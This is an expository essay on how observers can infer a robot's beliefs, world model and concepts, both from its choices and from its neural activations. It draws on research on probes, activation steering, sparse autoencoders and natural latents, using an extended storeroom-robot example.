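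Two robots with different categories can make the same choices. Suppose crates arrive on a belt in random order, half glossy and half matt. The robot has to pull each one as it comes, and succeeds with 90% of the matt crates and 50% of the glossy ones, or 70% overall. A robot that has learned about gloss and a robot that knows only the average will both switch at 7.

The manager can distinguish the robots by offering separate bets on glossy and matt crates. The robot that has learned about gloss will switch at 5 for glossy crates and at 9 for matt ones, while the other will switch at 7 for both. But he has to think of gloss first, as he had to with the planning descriptions in the previous section. He also has to give the robot a goal that mentions glossy crates. If it can pursue this goal, it already has some way of telling which crates are glossy, perhaps because he gave it one so that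 it would understand his instructions.

If the robot switches at 5 and 9, he learns that its choices depend on gloss or on something that goes with gloss, and that it has learned that the difference matters for pulling. The method can therefore be used to test a suspected category and find out what the robot associates with it, but it doesn't suggest new categories.

He might try to avoid his own vocabulary by describing goals in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Cifuentes points out that the theorem may then fail. If every state gives the same reading, the best choices no longer depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from those choices. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer could still recover in less extreme cases. Even where the method worked, it would give the probability that one camera image will follow another, which is very different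 from a category such as "crate".

### When the robot is wrong about the world

Now suppose the robot's pulls succeed 70% of the time, but it switches at 4. At that point, it prefers a bet with a 5% chance of success to one with a 95% chance. It is not competent in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't apply. But its choice would make sense if it expected its pulls to succeed only about 40% of the time.

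Richens and colleagues describe a version of their theorem for such cases. They assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's model, with the same error bound. The manager would conclude that, according to his robot's model, the robot succeeds between about 35% and 45% of the time.

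This version is closer to what he wants, but it assumes that the robot has a model. Richens and colleagues warn against reading too much into beliefs that an observer has fitted to behaviour, since an observer may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. The robot might also know that it succeeds 70% of the time but be bad at working out the odds.

Other researchers had already developed ways to infer mistaken beliefs from ordinary behaviour, without offering bets. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu and Schrater (2018) assume that an agent acts as well as possible given its own understanding of a task, which may be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) sets out the problem formally. A set of numbers θ describes what the agent wants, how it thinks the world changes, and how reliable it thinks its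 senses are. For each θ, there is a best way to behave. The researcher records what the agent does and looks for the θ that best explains it.

For example, crates might arrive at a chute every ten minutes on average, while a robot goes to check every five minutes and usually finds nothing. This might be the best schedule for a robot that expects a crate every five minutes. A researcher could work out the best schedule for many arrival rates and see which rate's schedule matched the robot's. The method would also estimate the robot's changing beliefs, such as how likely it thinks it is that a crate is waiting.

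The robot may instead know how often crates arrive, but value them so highly that frequent checking is worthwhile. Inverse rational control tries to estimate wants and beliefs together, so the researcher needs to observe the robot in situations where the two explanations predict different behaviour. Assuming that the agent acts as well as possible also rules out many explanations based on planning errors, even though behaviour alone cannot exclude them.

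Wu and Schrater tested their method on simulated agents that performed poorly at a foraging task, and recovered the agents' models and rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to tasks in which states and actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do. The researchers first trained controllers that act well across the whole range of θ, so that they didn't have to solve the task again for each value. They also recovered a simulated agent's model. Both tests used simulated agents, so the researchers could check their results against the right answers. But these agents act rationally on a model, and the method should work best on agents of that kind.

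As with the bets, the researcher chooses the categories. If none of the numbers in θ concerns colour, the method can't show that the robot expects red crates in the morning.

### Learning from mistakes at the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply a similar idea to people. Someone steering a remote-controlled machine may know exactly where it should go but misjudge what the controls do. Their method assumes that the person chooses action a in state s with probability

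e^Q(s,a) / (the sum of e^Q(s,a′) over all available actions a′)

where Q(s,a) is how well the person expects things to go after action a, given what they believe the action will do. If there are two actions with values of 2 and 0, the person chooses the better one about 88% of the time. The method adjusts the supposed beliefs until the person's actual choices become as probable as possible.

Unlike inverse rational control, this method needs tasks in which the researchers already know what the person wants. Reddy and colleagues say that it could in principle work without this knowledge, but that finding the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

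Even when the goal is known, several sets of beliefs may explain the same actions. Suppose a manager sends a robot to a shelf on its left and it steers right. The robot may believe that the controls are reversed, or that every control takes it to the left-hand shelf, in which case any action would make sense. To help tell which, the manager can also send it to a shelf on its right. If it then consistently steers left, a belief in reversed controls would explain why it chose each direction, which the other belief would not.

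Reddy and colleagues recommend using several tasks for this reason. They also try restricting the possible beliefs. The person may be wrong about which control does what, but every effect the person expects must be one that some control really has. Both measures made the recovered beliefs more accurate in simulations.

They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The beliefs their method recovered explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The researchers could also use these beliefs to help the players. When someone pressed a button, the program worked out where that person expected the spacecraft to go, then chose the control that would actually take it there.

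A test like this would also be useful for a robot. If correcting for a supposed false belief makes the robot succeed, that is better evidence that it holds the belief than a good fit to its past behaviour would be. The manager still wouldn't know whether the robot represents the belief as he does. A robot that steers right whenever its target is on the left may have no concept of "reversed controls", only a habit that produces the same actions.

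### Good directions from a bad map

A system can perform well with an incoherent model of the world, which may seem surprising if competent agents must contain accurate ones. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that these directions implied, it included streets that don't exist. The networks also did much worse when they had to handle detours.

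This is compatible with the theorem, because giving valid directions on ordinary journeys takes much less competence than the theorem requires. The networks had learned to predict the next turn, and an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without having a recoverable model. The theorem also implies that an agent with a badly wrong model must do badly at some sufficiently deep goal. The detours showed this in practice by making the networks use parts of the map that ordinary journeys had not tested.

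In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) think that most agents are like this. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present state cannot keep its failure rate within any fixed limit below 1 for goals of every depth. A single weak spot is enough to cause this, even if the agent rarely encounters it. They therefore look for the individual actions and outcomes that an agent has learned about accurately.

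In their slightly different bets, the robot chooses between succeeding exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. If it succeeds 70% of the time and makes ten attempts, seven successes are more likely than either six or eight, so as r increases, the best possible robot first chooses the lower number when r is 7. It would make the same choices for any probability between 7/11 and 8/11. The estimate is the midpoint, (7 + ½)/11, or about 0.68, so it can be wrong by at most 1/22, or about 0.045. The general bound from the original theorem is 0.145.

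In one experiment, Lu and colleagues used a maze with 625 positions. They put a key and a door where their procedure had certified the agent's model as accurate, and a pen and some paper where it had not. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When its goal was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Someone who had tested it only with the key and door would have thought it knew the maze.

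Certifying part of a model, however, requires the true probability or a good estimate of it. A manager can measure how often pulls succeed, but perhaps not for everything in the storeroom. Where the agent performs badly, Lu and colleagues make no claim about its model, because its planning may be at fault. They also prove that an observer can then construct a false model that makes the agent's poor choices look competent. A good fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the parts of a model that the agent does not use well.

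Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to concepts. They trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did well. To see how it would generalise, they then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces acting on the planets. If the network had learned Newton's laws from the orbits, its force predictions should have followed those laws, but they did not.

This is consistent with the theorem too. The theorem concerns the probabilities of moving between states, and an agent could get all of these right without having any concept of force or mass. The researchers' method, called an inductive bias probe, instead tests which cases a system treats as similar when it learns something new. The manager could do much the same by watching which other crates his robot grips more tightly after it has dropped one.

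## What does looking inside the robot add?

So far the storeroom manager has studied only his robot's behaviour, which can't show him how many categories lie behind a rule, or whether the robot predicts what will happen rather than looking up stored answers. If the robot runs on a neural network, he can also record the network's internal activity, which gives him new evidence about both questions.

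The activity inside a robot's neural network is hard to read. The network processes its input in stages called layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. OpenVLA, for example, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its layers produce lists of 4,096 numbers, none of which is labelled "red" or "crate", for instance.

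### Training and checking a probe

To look for warmth, the manager could show the robot several hundred crates, record the activations each time, and note whether the crate was warm. He would then train a probe on most of these records and test it on the rest. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so ŷ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the crate is warm. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one could compute the property itself. If the probe were a large image-recognition network, it might succeed with any activations that preserved the camera image, and the manager would learn little about his robot.

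Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained 66 linear probes on OpenVLA, one for objects and one for actions at each of 33 layers. A simulated robot carried out ten tasks that each involved putting a black bowl on a plate. A program labelled every moment with predicates, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, whether the gripper had grasped it, and which object the arm should move towards next. The team wanted to pass the probes' outputs to a separate reasoning program that could detect contradictions, such as a bowl that was both on the plate and in the drawer.

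They used five successful attempts at each task and kept each attempt entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Neighbouring moments in an attempt are almost identical, so if an attempt were split between the two, a probe could score well by memorising the training data. The probes' accuracy was above 90% at most layers.

That figure means little without a comparison. If a bowl is in the drawer in 5% of the recorded moments, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. Lu and colleagues removed only labels that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, so some of their scores may be inflated in this way. But the probes at the first layer did much worse, which suggests that the others weren't just predicting the more common answer. The researchers also point out that their tasks were very similar. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in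 the same place each time, and the destination was always the plate, so a probe might have done well by detecting how far the robot had got in a familiar routine.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for probes of language models, called a control task. In the storeroom, the manager would assign each crate at random to group 1 or group 2, train a probe to predict the group, and test it on new views of the same crates. If the probe learns these meaningless groups as well as it learned warmth, its success with warmth may show only that it can memorise crates. Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. This network hasn't learned anything, but it still passes on much of its input, so if the probe does equally well there, it is not detecting anything the robot has learned.

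### When a network ignores what a probe can read

A probe can pass all these checks even if the rest of the network ignores the property. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a clear example in simulated robots. They gave five vision-language-action models various kinds of instruction, including correct, blank and negated ones. A linear probe on each model's later layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy.

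The instruction often made little difference to what the robots did. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 100% of one set of tasks with the correct instruction and 96% with none. When the researchers told another model, π0.5, not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. But in tasks where the scene did not make the goal clear, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 98% to 12% without an instruction. The same model can therefore use a piece of information in one situation and not in another.

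If the manager trains his warmth probe on the usual deliveries, it may detect colour instead, because all the warm crates in them are red. He needs some cold red crates to train the probe properly, just as he needed them to test the robot's behaviour.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether the robot uses warmth, the manager can change the activations while the robot works and leave the crate as it is. The probe's weights tell him what to change. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a formula for the smallest change u that brings a linear probe's reading to a chosen target:

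u = (target − reading) × w / ‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. Suppose a probe reads the height of the gripper from only two activations, with weights of 3 and 4 and no constant. If the activations are 2 and 1, the reading is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 centimetres. To lower it to 5, the manager adds −5 × (3, 4)/25, which is (−0.6, −0.8). The activations become 1.4 and 0.2, and the reading is now 5.

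The formula guarantees the new reading, so testing the method means checking whether the gripper actually moves lower. Buurmeijer and colleagues applied the method to π0.5 in simulation and on a physical robot. They report that the robot more often stayed within the limits they set, while still carrying out its tasks.

Changing activations can also affect behaviour just by disrupting the network, so these experiments need controls too. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) included controls when they tested a physical UR5 arm in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Vision-language-action models usually start out as models that produce text, and each of their internal units pushes the output towards certain words. The researchers therefore selected groups of units associated with words such as "slow" or "low" and made them more active.

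The arm's first task was to put a toy penguin into a basket. It had learned this from demonstrations in which people lifted the penguin to various heights, but no instruction mentioned height. Over ten runs for each condition, the arm took the lowest path when the researchers activated the "low" group. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had less effect, and activating random units had little effect. In a second task, the "slow" group produced the shortest movements. That result is less direct because the arm carried out the unmodified model's movements while the researchers recorded what the altered versions would have done.

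The "high" and "fast" groups made hardly any difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast. They also warn that a group of units chosen for its words may mix different behaviours, such as moving slowly to be careful and moving slowly because the robot is stuck. But the experiment shows that something connected with the word "low" can affect how a robot moves, even though nobody had labelled any movement as low.

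### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Researchers can intervene on a network successfully and still describe its categories wrongly. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves. Its input was only the sequence of squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to produce legal moves almost every time. It might have done this by keeping track of the discs or by learning many statistics about which moves tend to follow which.

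Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, did well. They then changed the activations until the probe read a disc as the opposite colour. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. They concluded that the network used an internal model of the board, but represented the board in a nonlinear way.

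Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probes but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the probes could read the board almost perfectly. The researchers could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board just by adding or subtracting a single direction.

Some arithmetic shows why the labels mattered so much. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does.

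| m | t | m × t | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | white |

The colour depends on the product of m and t, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Both m and t average 0 across the two black cases, and also across the two white ones. Any linear probe therefore gives both groups the same average score, so it can't put all the black cases above a threshold and all the white ones below it. A probe with an extra layer can compute the product itself.

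"Mine" and "theirs" also suit the network's task better than "black" and "white". The network predicts moves for both players, and a legal move always traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour the player has. With "mine" and "theirs", the network needs one set of rules for both players instead of one for each colour.

Li and colleagues correctly found that the network tracked the discs, but if they had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that it didn't. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a property is missing. Their successful probes were also misleading, because they made it natural to assume that the network used the same categories that people use to describe the board.

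The gap between the simple (linear) and the complicated probes was a clue that the labels were wrong. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) compares both kinds of probe on a robot model, using them to read how its surroundings change from moment to moment. The linear probes were significantly better in 13 of 48 comparisons, and the complicated ones were never significantly better. But this doesn't show that the researchers chose the model's own categories. If a storeroom robot's real category were "crates that slip", a linear probe for "glossy" might still do well, because glossy crates usually slip.

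### Letting the network suggest the features

Nanda and colleagues had to think of the distinction between "mine" and "theirs" themselves. That was possible in a game with two players, but a robot in a storeroom might use thousands of distinctions, many of which nobody would guess. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find them without labels.

Looking inside the robot means dealing with what researchers call superposition. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a robot's network represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers. Each number therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as what the gripper is about to do, is spread over several numbers.

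The autoencoder takes a list of activations h and calculates a value for each of a large number of features. It keeps the k largest values, sets all the others to zero, and tries to rebuild the original activations from what remains:

z = the k largest entries of (W₁h + b₁), with the rest set to 0

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make ĥ as close to h as possible. For OpenVLA, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which about 64 were active at a time. Because so few features can be active at once, each one has to account for something that recurs. A researcher then tries to name each feature, for example "gripper closing", by looking at the moments when it is most active.

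The result is only one possible list of the robot's concepts, and a different list would often do just as well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training started. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were the same each time. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. Two features from different autoencoders may also have similar directions but different effects on the output, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing the effects of removing them as well as their directions.

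An accurate reconstruction may still leave out something important. At one layer of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' autoencoder accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the activations. Yet replacing the activations with their reconstructions cut the robot's success rate in simulation from 68% to 0.2%. The researchers think this happened because OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can change which value it picks, and the mistakes then accumulate. The same replacement did almost no harm to π0.5, whose movements vary continuously.

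They also removed features one at a time. For each model, they selected features that changed when the arm did something distinctive, such as grasping or releasing an object, and compared them with randomly chosen ones. π0.5 has one part that handles images and language and another, called the action expert, that generates movements. The table gives average success rates in simulation for three of the layers they tested.

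| Where the feature was | Nothing removed | One event-related feature removed | One random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 73.0% |

A drop to 0.8% shows that the robot can't work without the feature, but not much about what the feature stands for. Removing a feature selected for one task harmed other tasks about as much, so many of these features probably help move the arm in general. Features that had no effect when removed may still matter, since others may do the same job. Grant and colleagues also removed single features and, depending on the model, found no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried.

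Amplifying a feature can be more informative than removing it. In one simulated task, amplifying a single feature made π0.5 lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher on average, and the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts. Connecting that feature with height is much easier than interpreting one whose removal stops the robot working.

Jin and colleagues also tested a physical robot, a Mobile ALOHA, which they told to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing certain features made its arm stop further from the chips it had been told to approach, but they could not reliably control which colour it approached. The experiment therefore leaves open whether these features had to do with colour or only with reaching.

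Some features may not correspond to general categories. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, report that the large majority of the features they found matched particular sequences in the training demonstrations. They sorted features automatically using measures such as coverage, the fraction of recorded episodes in which a feature is active at least once. A feature that responds to grasping in general will switch on briefly in many episodes, while one that matches a memorised sequence may stay active throughout one episode and be almost inactive in the others.

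Many features fall between memorised and general. One was most active when the robot grasped chess pieces in a particular office, but responded more weakly to chessboards elsewhere. Features were more general when the training data were more varied. Strengthening general features in simulation made the robot behave in ways that fitted their descriptions. Anyone writing down such a robot's ontology would have to decide what to do with memorised features, because the network may distinguish something like "the third demonstration in the office", which is hardly a kind of thing.

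### Objects or places

If an object was always in the same place during training, a robot may have learned to go to the object or to the place. The CoinRun agent posed the same problem. To find out which the robot had learned, Grant and colleagues transplanted activations instead of changing a single feature. They recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task. Then, while π0.5 attempted another task in a different scene, they overwrote the expert's activations with the recorded ones, moment by moment.

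The researchers argued that the robot should look for the soup in the new scene if the transplanted activations meant "pick up the soup", and repeat the old path if they meant "go to this spot". In 1,968 simulated trials, π0.5's movements resembled the old task more than the new one at 99.6% of the moments when there was a clear difference. The figures for two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, were only 52.1% and 57.0%, so the result doesn't hold for every design.

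The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm, using two tasks: stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. When they told the arm to move the toy but transplanted activations from the blocks task, it did the blocks task in all 26 trials. The reverse transplant worked in 18 of 26 trials. Random changes to the activations, of the same size, made the arm do the other task once in 48 trials. The researchers then took the object needed for the transplanted task and moved it 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed on empty air or on whatever was there.

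Grant and colleagues transplanted activations into the last two of the action expert's eighteen layers, and they conclude that the robot has learned movements tied to fixed positions. However, the activity in those layers may already be close to a set of movement commands. Replaying such commands would send the arm along its old path even if earlier layers had identified and located the object. Without the transplant, the robot did go to the moved object. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the final layers represent a movement than of whether the robot has a category for the toy.

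### Finding a plan

Activations can also help show whether an agent uses its model of the world to plan, a question Richens and colleagues left open. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated this in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error, without a built-in world model or planning procedure.

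The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which direction the player would next step onto it from, if at all. Other probes predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. The probes predicted many of these moves before the network made them, and the predicted moves formed connected routes. The routes improved when the network had extra time to compute before acting. When the researchers added the activations for a different route, the network often followed that route.

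A list of stored reactions wouldn't explain these results. If the network had only learned what to do in each position, it would not need to represent later moves, and altering those representations should not have changed its route. The researchers again chose the categories, here squares and directions, but the game's rules make these fairly natural choices.

### A robot driven by curiosity

None of these systems is much like Borgo's self-taught robots, because people selected the demonstrations or the goals. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) describes a closer match, a simulated robot with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16 × 16 pixel camera. It receives rewards for carrying out commands such as "push left red pillar", but also for movements whose results teach it something new and for moving in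 varied ways.

There were 180 possible commands, combining six verbs, six colours and five shapes. The researchers trained ten robots on 60 of these and tested them on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, the robots succeeded at the untrained commands 85.1% of the time on average. Robots without the reward for curiosity succeeded 41% of the time, but reached 80.8% after twice as much training. Curiosity seems to have made the learning faster, but wasn't essential to it.

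To see how the robots represented the commands, the researchers plotted the robots' activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Halfway through training, the verbs formed a somewhat different pattern for each colour. By the end, the pattern was much the same for every colour. We would expect this if a robot represents "push left" and "red" separately and combines them. We would have no reason to expect such a regular pattern if it had memorised each command as a whole.

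In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. To obey "watch magenta pillar", a robot had to go near the green pole, and to obey the command to be near the green pole, it had to watch the magenta pillar. Nine of the ten robots first improved at these commands, then got worse, then improved again. Children learning English often similarly say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. Plots for one robot suggest a reason. Halfway through training, it had grouped "watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" commands, as the general rule would predict. By the end, the command had moved close to the "be near" commands, which matched its actual meaning.

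However, the researchers did not change these activations to test whether the robot's actions depended on the pattern. The robot also got its verbs, colours and shapes from a simulated tutor, which used them to give commands and to tell the robot which goal it had achieved whenever it achieved one. The experiment shows how a robot can learn to organise human categories for itself, but a robot that explored without a tutor might form quite different categories.

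### Robots that behave alike

Robots with two categories, one category or eight stored responses can all leave exactly the crates that are red or heavy, but the manager could tell the robots apart by changing their activations. If he suppresses whatever makes each robot leave a red, light crate, the robot with two categories should still leave a grey, heavy one. The robot with one category should start to move both. The robot with stored responses should change its response only to the exact kind of crate he used, so it might move a red, light crate that is cold and still leave one that is warm.

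Even then, he would have to say which part of the robot he means. The robot with a single category still receives colour information from its camera, so its early layers may well distinguish red from grey before later ones merge red crates with heavy ones. He needs only the merged category to predict whether the robot will leave a crate, but he may also need the earlier distinction to predict what it could quickly learn to do next.

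Internal evidence can also help to show whether a robot that leaves only red crates goes by colour or mistakes redness for warmth. The manager could train a warmth probe on crates that are not red and then show the robot a cold red crate. If the probe indicates warmth, and the robot moves the crate once he cancels the internal activity behind that reading, it looks much more likely that the robot mistook the crate for a warm one. Someone could still object that the activity stands for "red or warm", in which case the robot has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and many think the answer depends on how the activity came to have its role, a history that may be lost if nobody recorded the robot's learning.

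Looking inside the robot rules out some of Armstrong and Mindermann's odder explanations but not others. If a network calculates a value for every available action and then takes the one with the highest value, it isn't merely carrying out a stored policy. But one can still multiply all the values by −1 and say that the robot always picks what it likes least. Quine's rabbit problem also remains. The manager can say that some activity represents a lasting crate or a series of crate stages, and either way he will predict the same result for every change he makes to that activity.

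## What if the robot's concepts have no human counterpart?

When the storeroom manager painted a crate red or trained a probe for warmth, he was looking for a concept he already had. His robot may instead rely on a distinction that he has no word for and perhaps could not learn to make. Borgo thinks that because robots and people sense and process the world differently, they may act on views of reality that are incompatible, and perhaps largely impossible to communicate.

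### Three imagined robots

Borgo gives three examples. The first robot senses its surroundings at regular intervals, and each reading replaces the last. Its concepts include objects with properties such as position, but not events. When a crate falls off a shelf, one reading has a crate on the shelf and the next has a crate on the floor, but nothing corresponds to the fall. The robot could still develop a notion of cause from regularities in its readings.

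The second robot has sensors for compounds such as fluorides, chlorides and nitrates. It sorts the world by substance and concentration, and may ignore shape or whether two things are connected. It might treat two leaking sacks of fertiliser and the dust between them as a single patch of nitrate.

The third robot compares its sensor readings with target readings. When the readings from some direction differ from the targets, it changes whatever it can reach in that direction, which also changes its next targets. Its world consists of satisfactory and unsatisfactory areas. How far each area extends depends on the robot's position, its internal state, which sensors it is using and how far the readings are from their targets. Borgo thinks such a robot would not distinguish between regions of space, physical objects and their qualities, although today's top-level ontologies generally do.

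Brodaric, reviewing Borgo's draft, found the first two robots compatible with existing ontologies. Ontologists already separate things that persist, such as crates, from things that happen, such as falls, and the first robot only lacks a category for things that happen. The second robot's categories could extend an existing ontology, a point already in the draft. Brodaric suggested placing such differences on a spectrum from minor to major.

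The third robot belongs nearer the major end, but even its categories have some human parallels. People use expressions such as "within reach" and "in my way", which apply to different things depending on who is speaking and where they are. The manager could define an unsatisfactory area as a relation between a place, a moment and the state of the robot. His definition might be correct, but he couldn't apply it by looking round the storeroom, because it depends partly on something inside the robot.

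Schlieder, the other reviewer, thought the draft too optimistic about how well people understand one another, since even applied ontologists struggle to agree on a foundational ontology. If people can work together without such an agreement, people and robots may still be able to communicate without one. His restatement of Borgo's argument in terms of inductive bias also makes the question easier to test, because researchers can train systems with different inductive biases and see how much their categories differ.

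### When a translation must exist

The opposing view is that the world itself pushes learners towards the same concepts. John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already narrowed down what words might refer to. Wentworth and Lorell then prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept must be translatable into another's.

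They represent concepts as latents, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Suppose every truck that arrives at the storeroom comes from either a cold warehouse or a heated one. Let X₁ be the temperatures of the crates at the front of the truck, X₂ the temperatures at the back, and Λ the warehouse. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

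- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose the robot makes the same predictions as the manager about X₁ and X₂, but explains them with its own latent. If that latent also meets the mediation condition, its value determines which warehouse the truck came from. This is because the latent must account for all the information that the front and back share, and that includes the warehouse, since the manager can work it out from either one alone.

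No weaker condition would guarantee this. The robot could use either the front temperatures or the back temperatures as its latent, since both trivially meet the mediation condition. So a concept is translatable in every case only if the manager can work it out from either set alone.

The result also holds approximately. In one example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The second batch nearly always shows whether the first was mostly heads, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about whether the first batch was mostly heads.

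This helps the manager find his own concepts in the robot but is less useful for understanding the robot's concepts. If the robot's latent combines the warehouse with some detail of how the crates were packed, he can extract the warehouse from it, but he can't reconstruct the packing detail from his own concept. The theorem also requires two sets of observations about which he and the robot agree, and he may share few observations with a robot that senses only chemicals.

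Agreement about past observations isn't enough either. In the storeroom's original record, the red crates were exactly the heavy ones. If X₁ is a crate's colour and X₂ its weight, "red" and "heavy" each meet both conditions and translate perfectly into each other, but the translation fails once a red crate arrives that isn't heavy.

A translation can also exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, on intuitive grounds, that many kinds of system will come to use natural latents. A natural latent carries the least information a mediator can, so it is efficient for a system with limited capacity to represent. Whether real systems do so is an empirical question.

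### Comparing neural networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data for different purposes. A network turns each item into a list of numbers, which places some items closer together than others. To compare two networks, the researchers find an item's nearest neighbours in each and calculate what fraction the two sets share. The average over all items is 1 if the two sets always match.

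Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. In another test, vision models processed pictures from Wikipedia and language models processed the captions. For each of 1,024 items, the test compared the ten other items that each model represented as most similar, called its neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the shared fraction reached only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 for a single pair of layers. The networks therefore agree much more than unrelated ones would, but still disagree about most neighbours.

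Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why models' representations converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also report that models which learn how often colours occur together, in text or in pictures, arrange the colours roughly as people perceive them. A system that has read about red and orange but never seen them can therefore place them near each other.

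These reasons apply less well to Borgo's robots. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that systems built for one purpose may find shortcuts, and that robotics does not yet show the same convergence. Their mathematical argument strictly holds only if every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying event, and a camera and a nitrate sensor do not. Language and vision models became more alike when they used more detailed captions, so shared information seems to matter.

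Some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that larger networks can score higher even when they have nothing in common. Their lists of numbers are longer, which raises some scores by chance, and they have more layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then measured the scores that chance alone would produce.

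They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with linear CKA, a common measure that compares the overall arrangement of items. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near one another, but not in how far apart they place them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend in the overall arrangement, because it dealt with the best match across layers, and they consider the question open.

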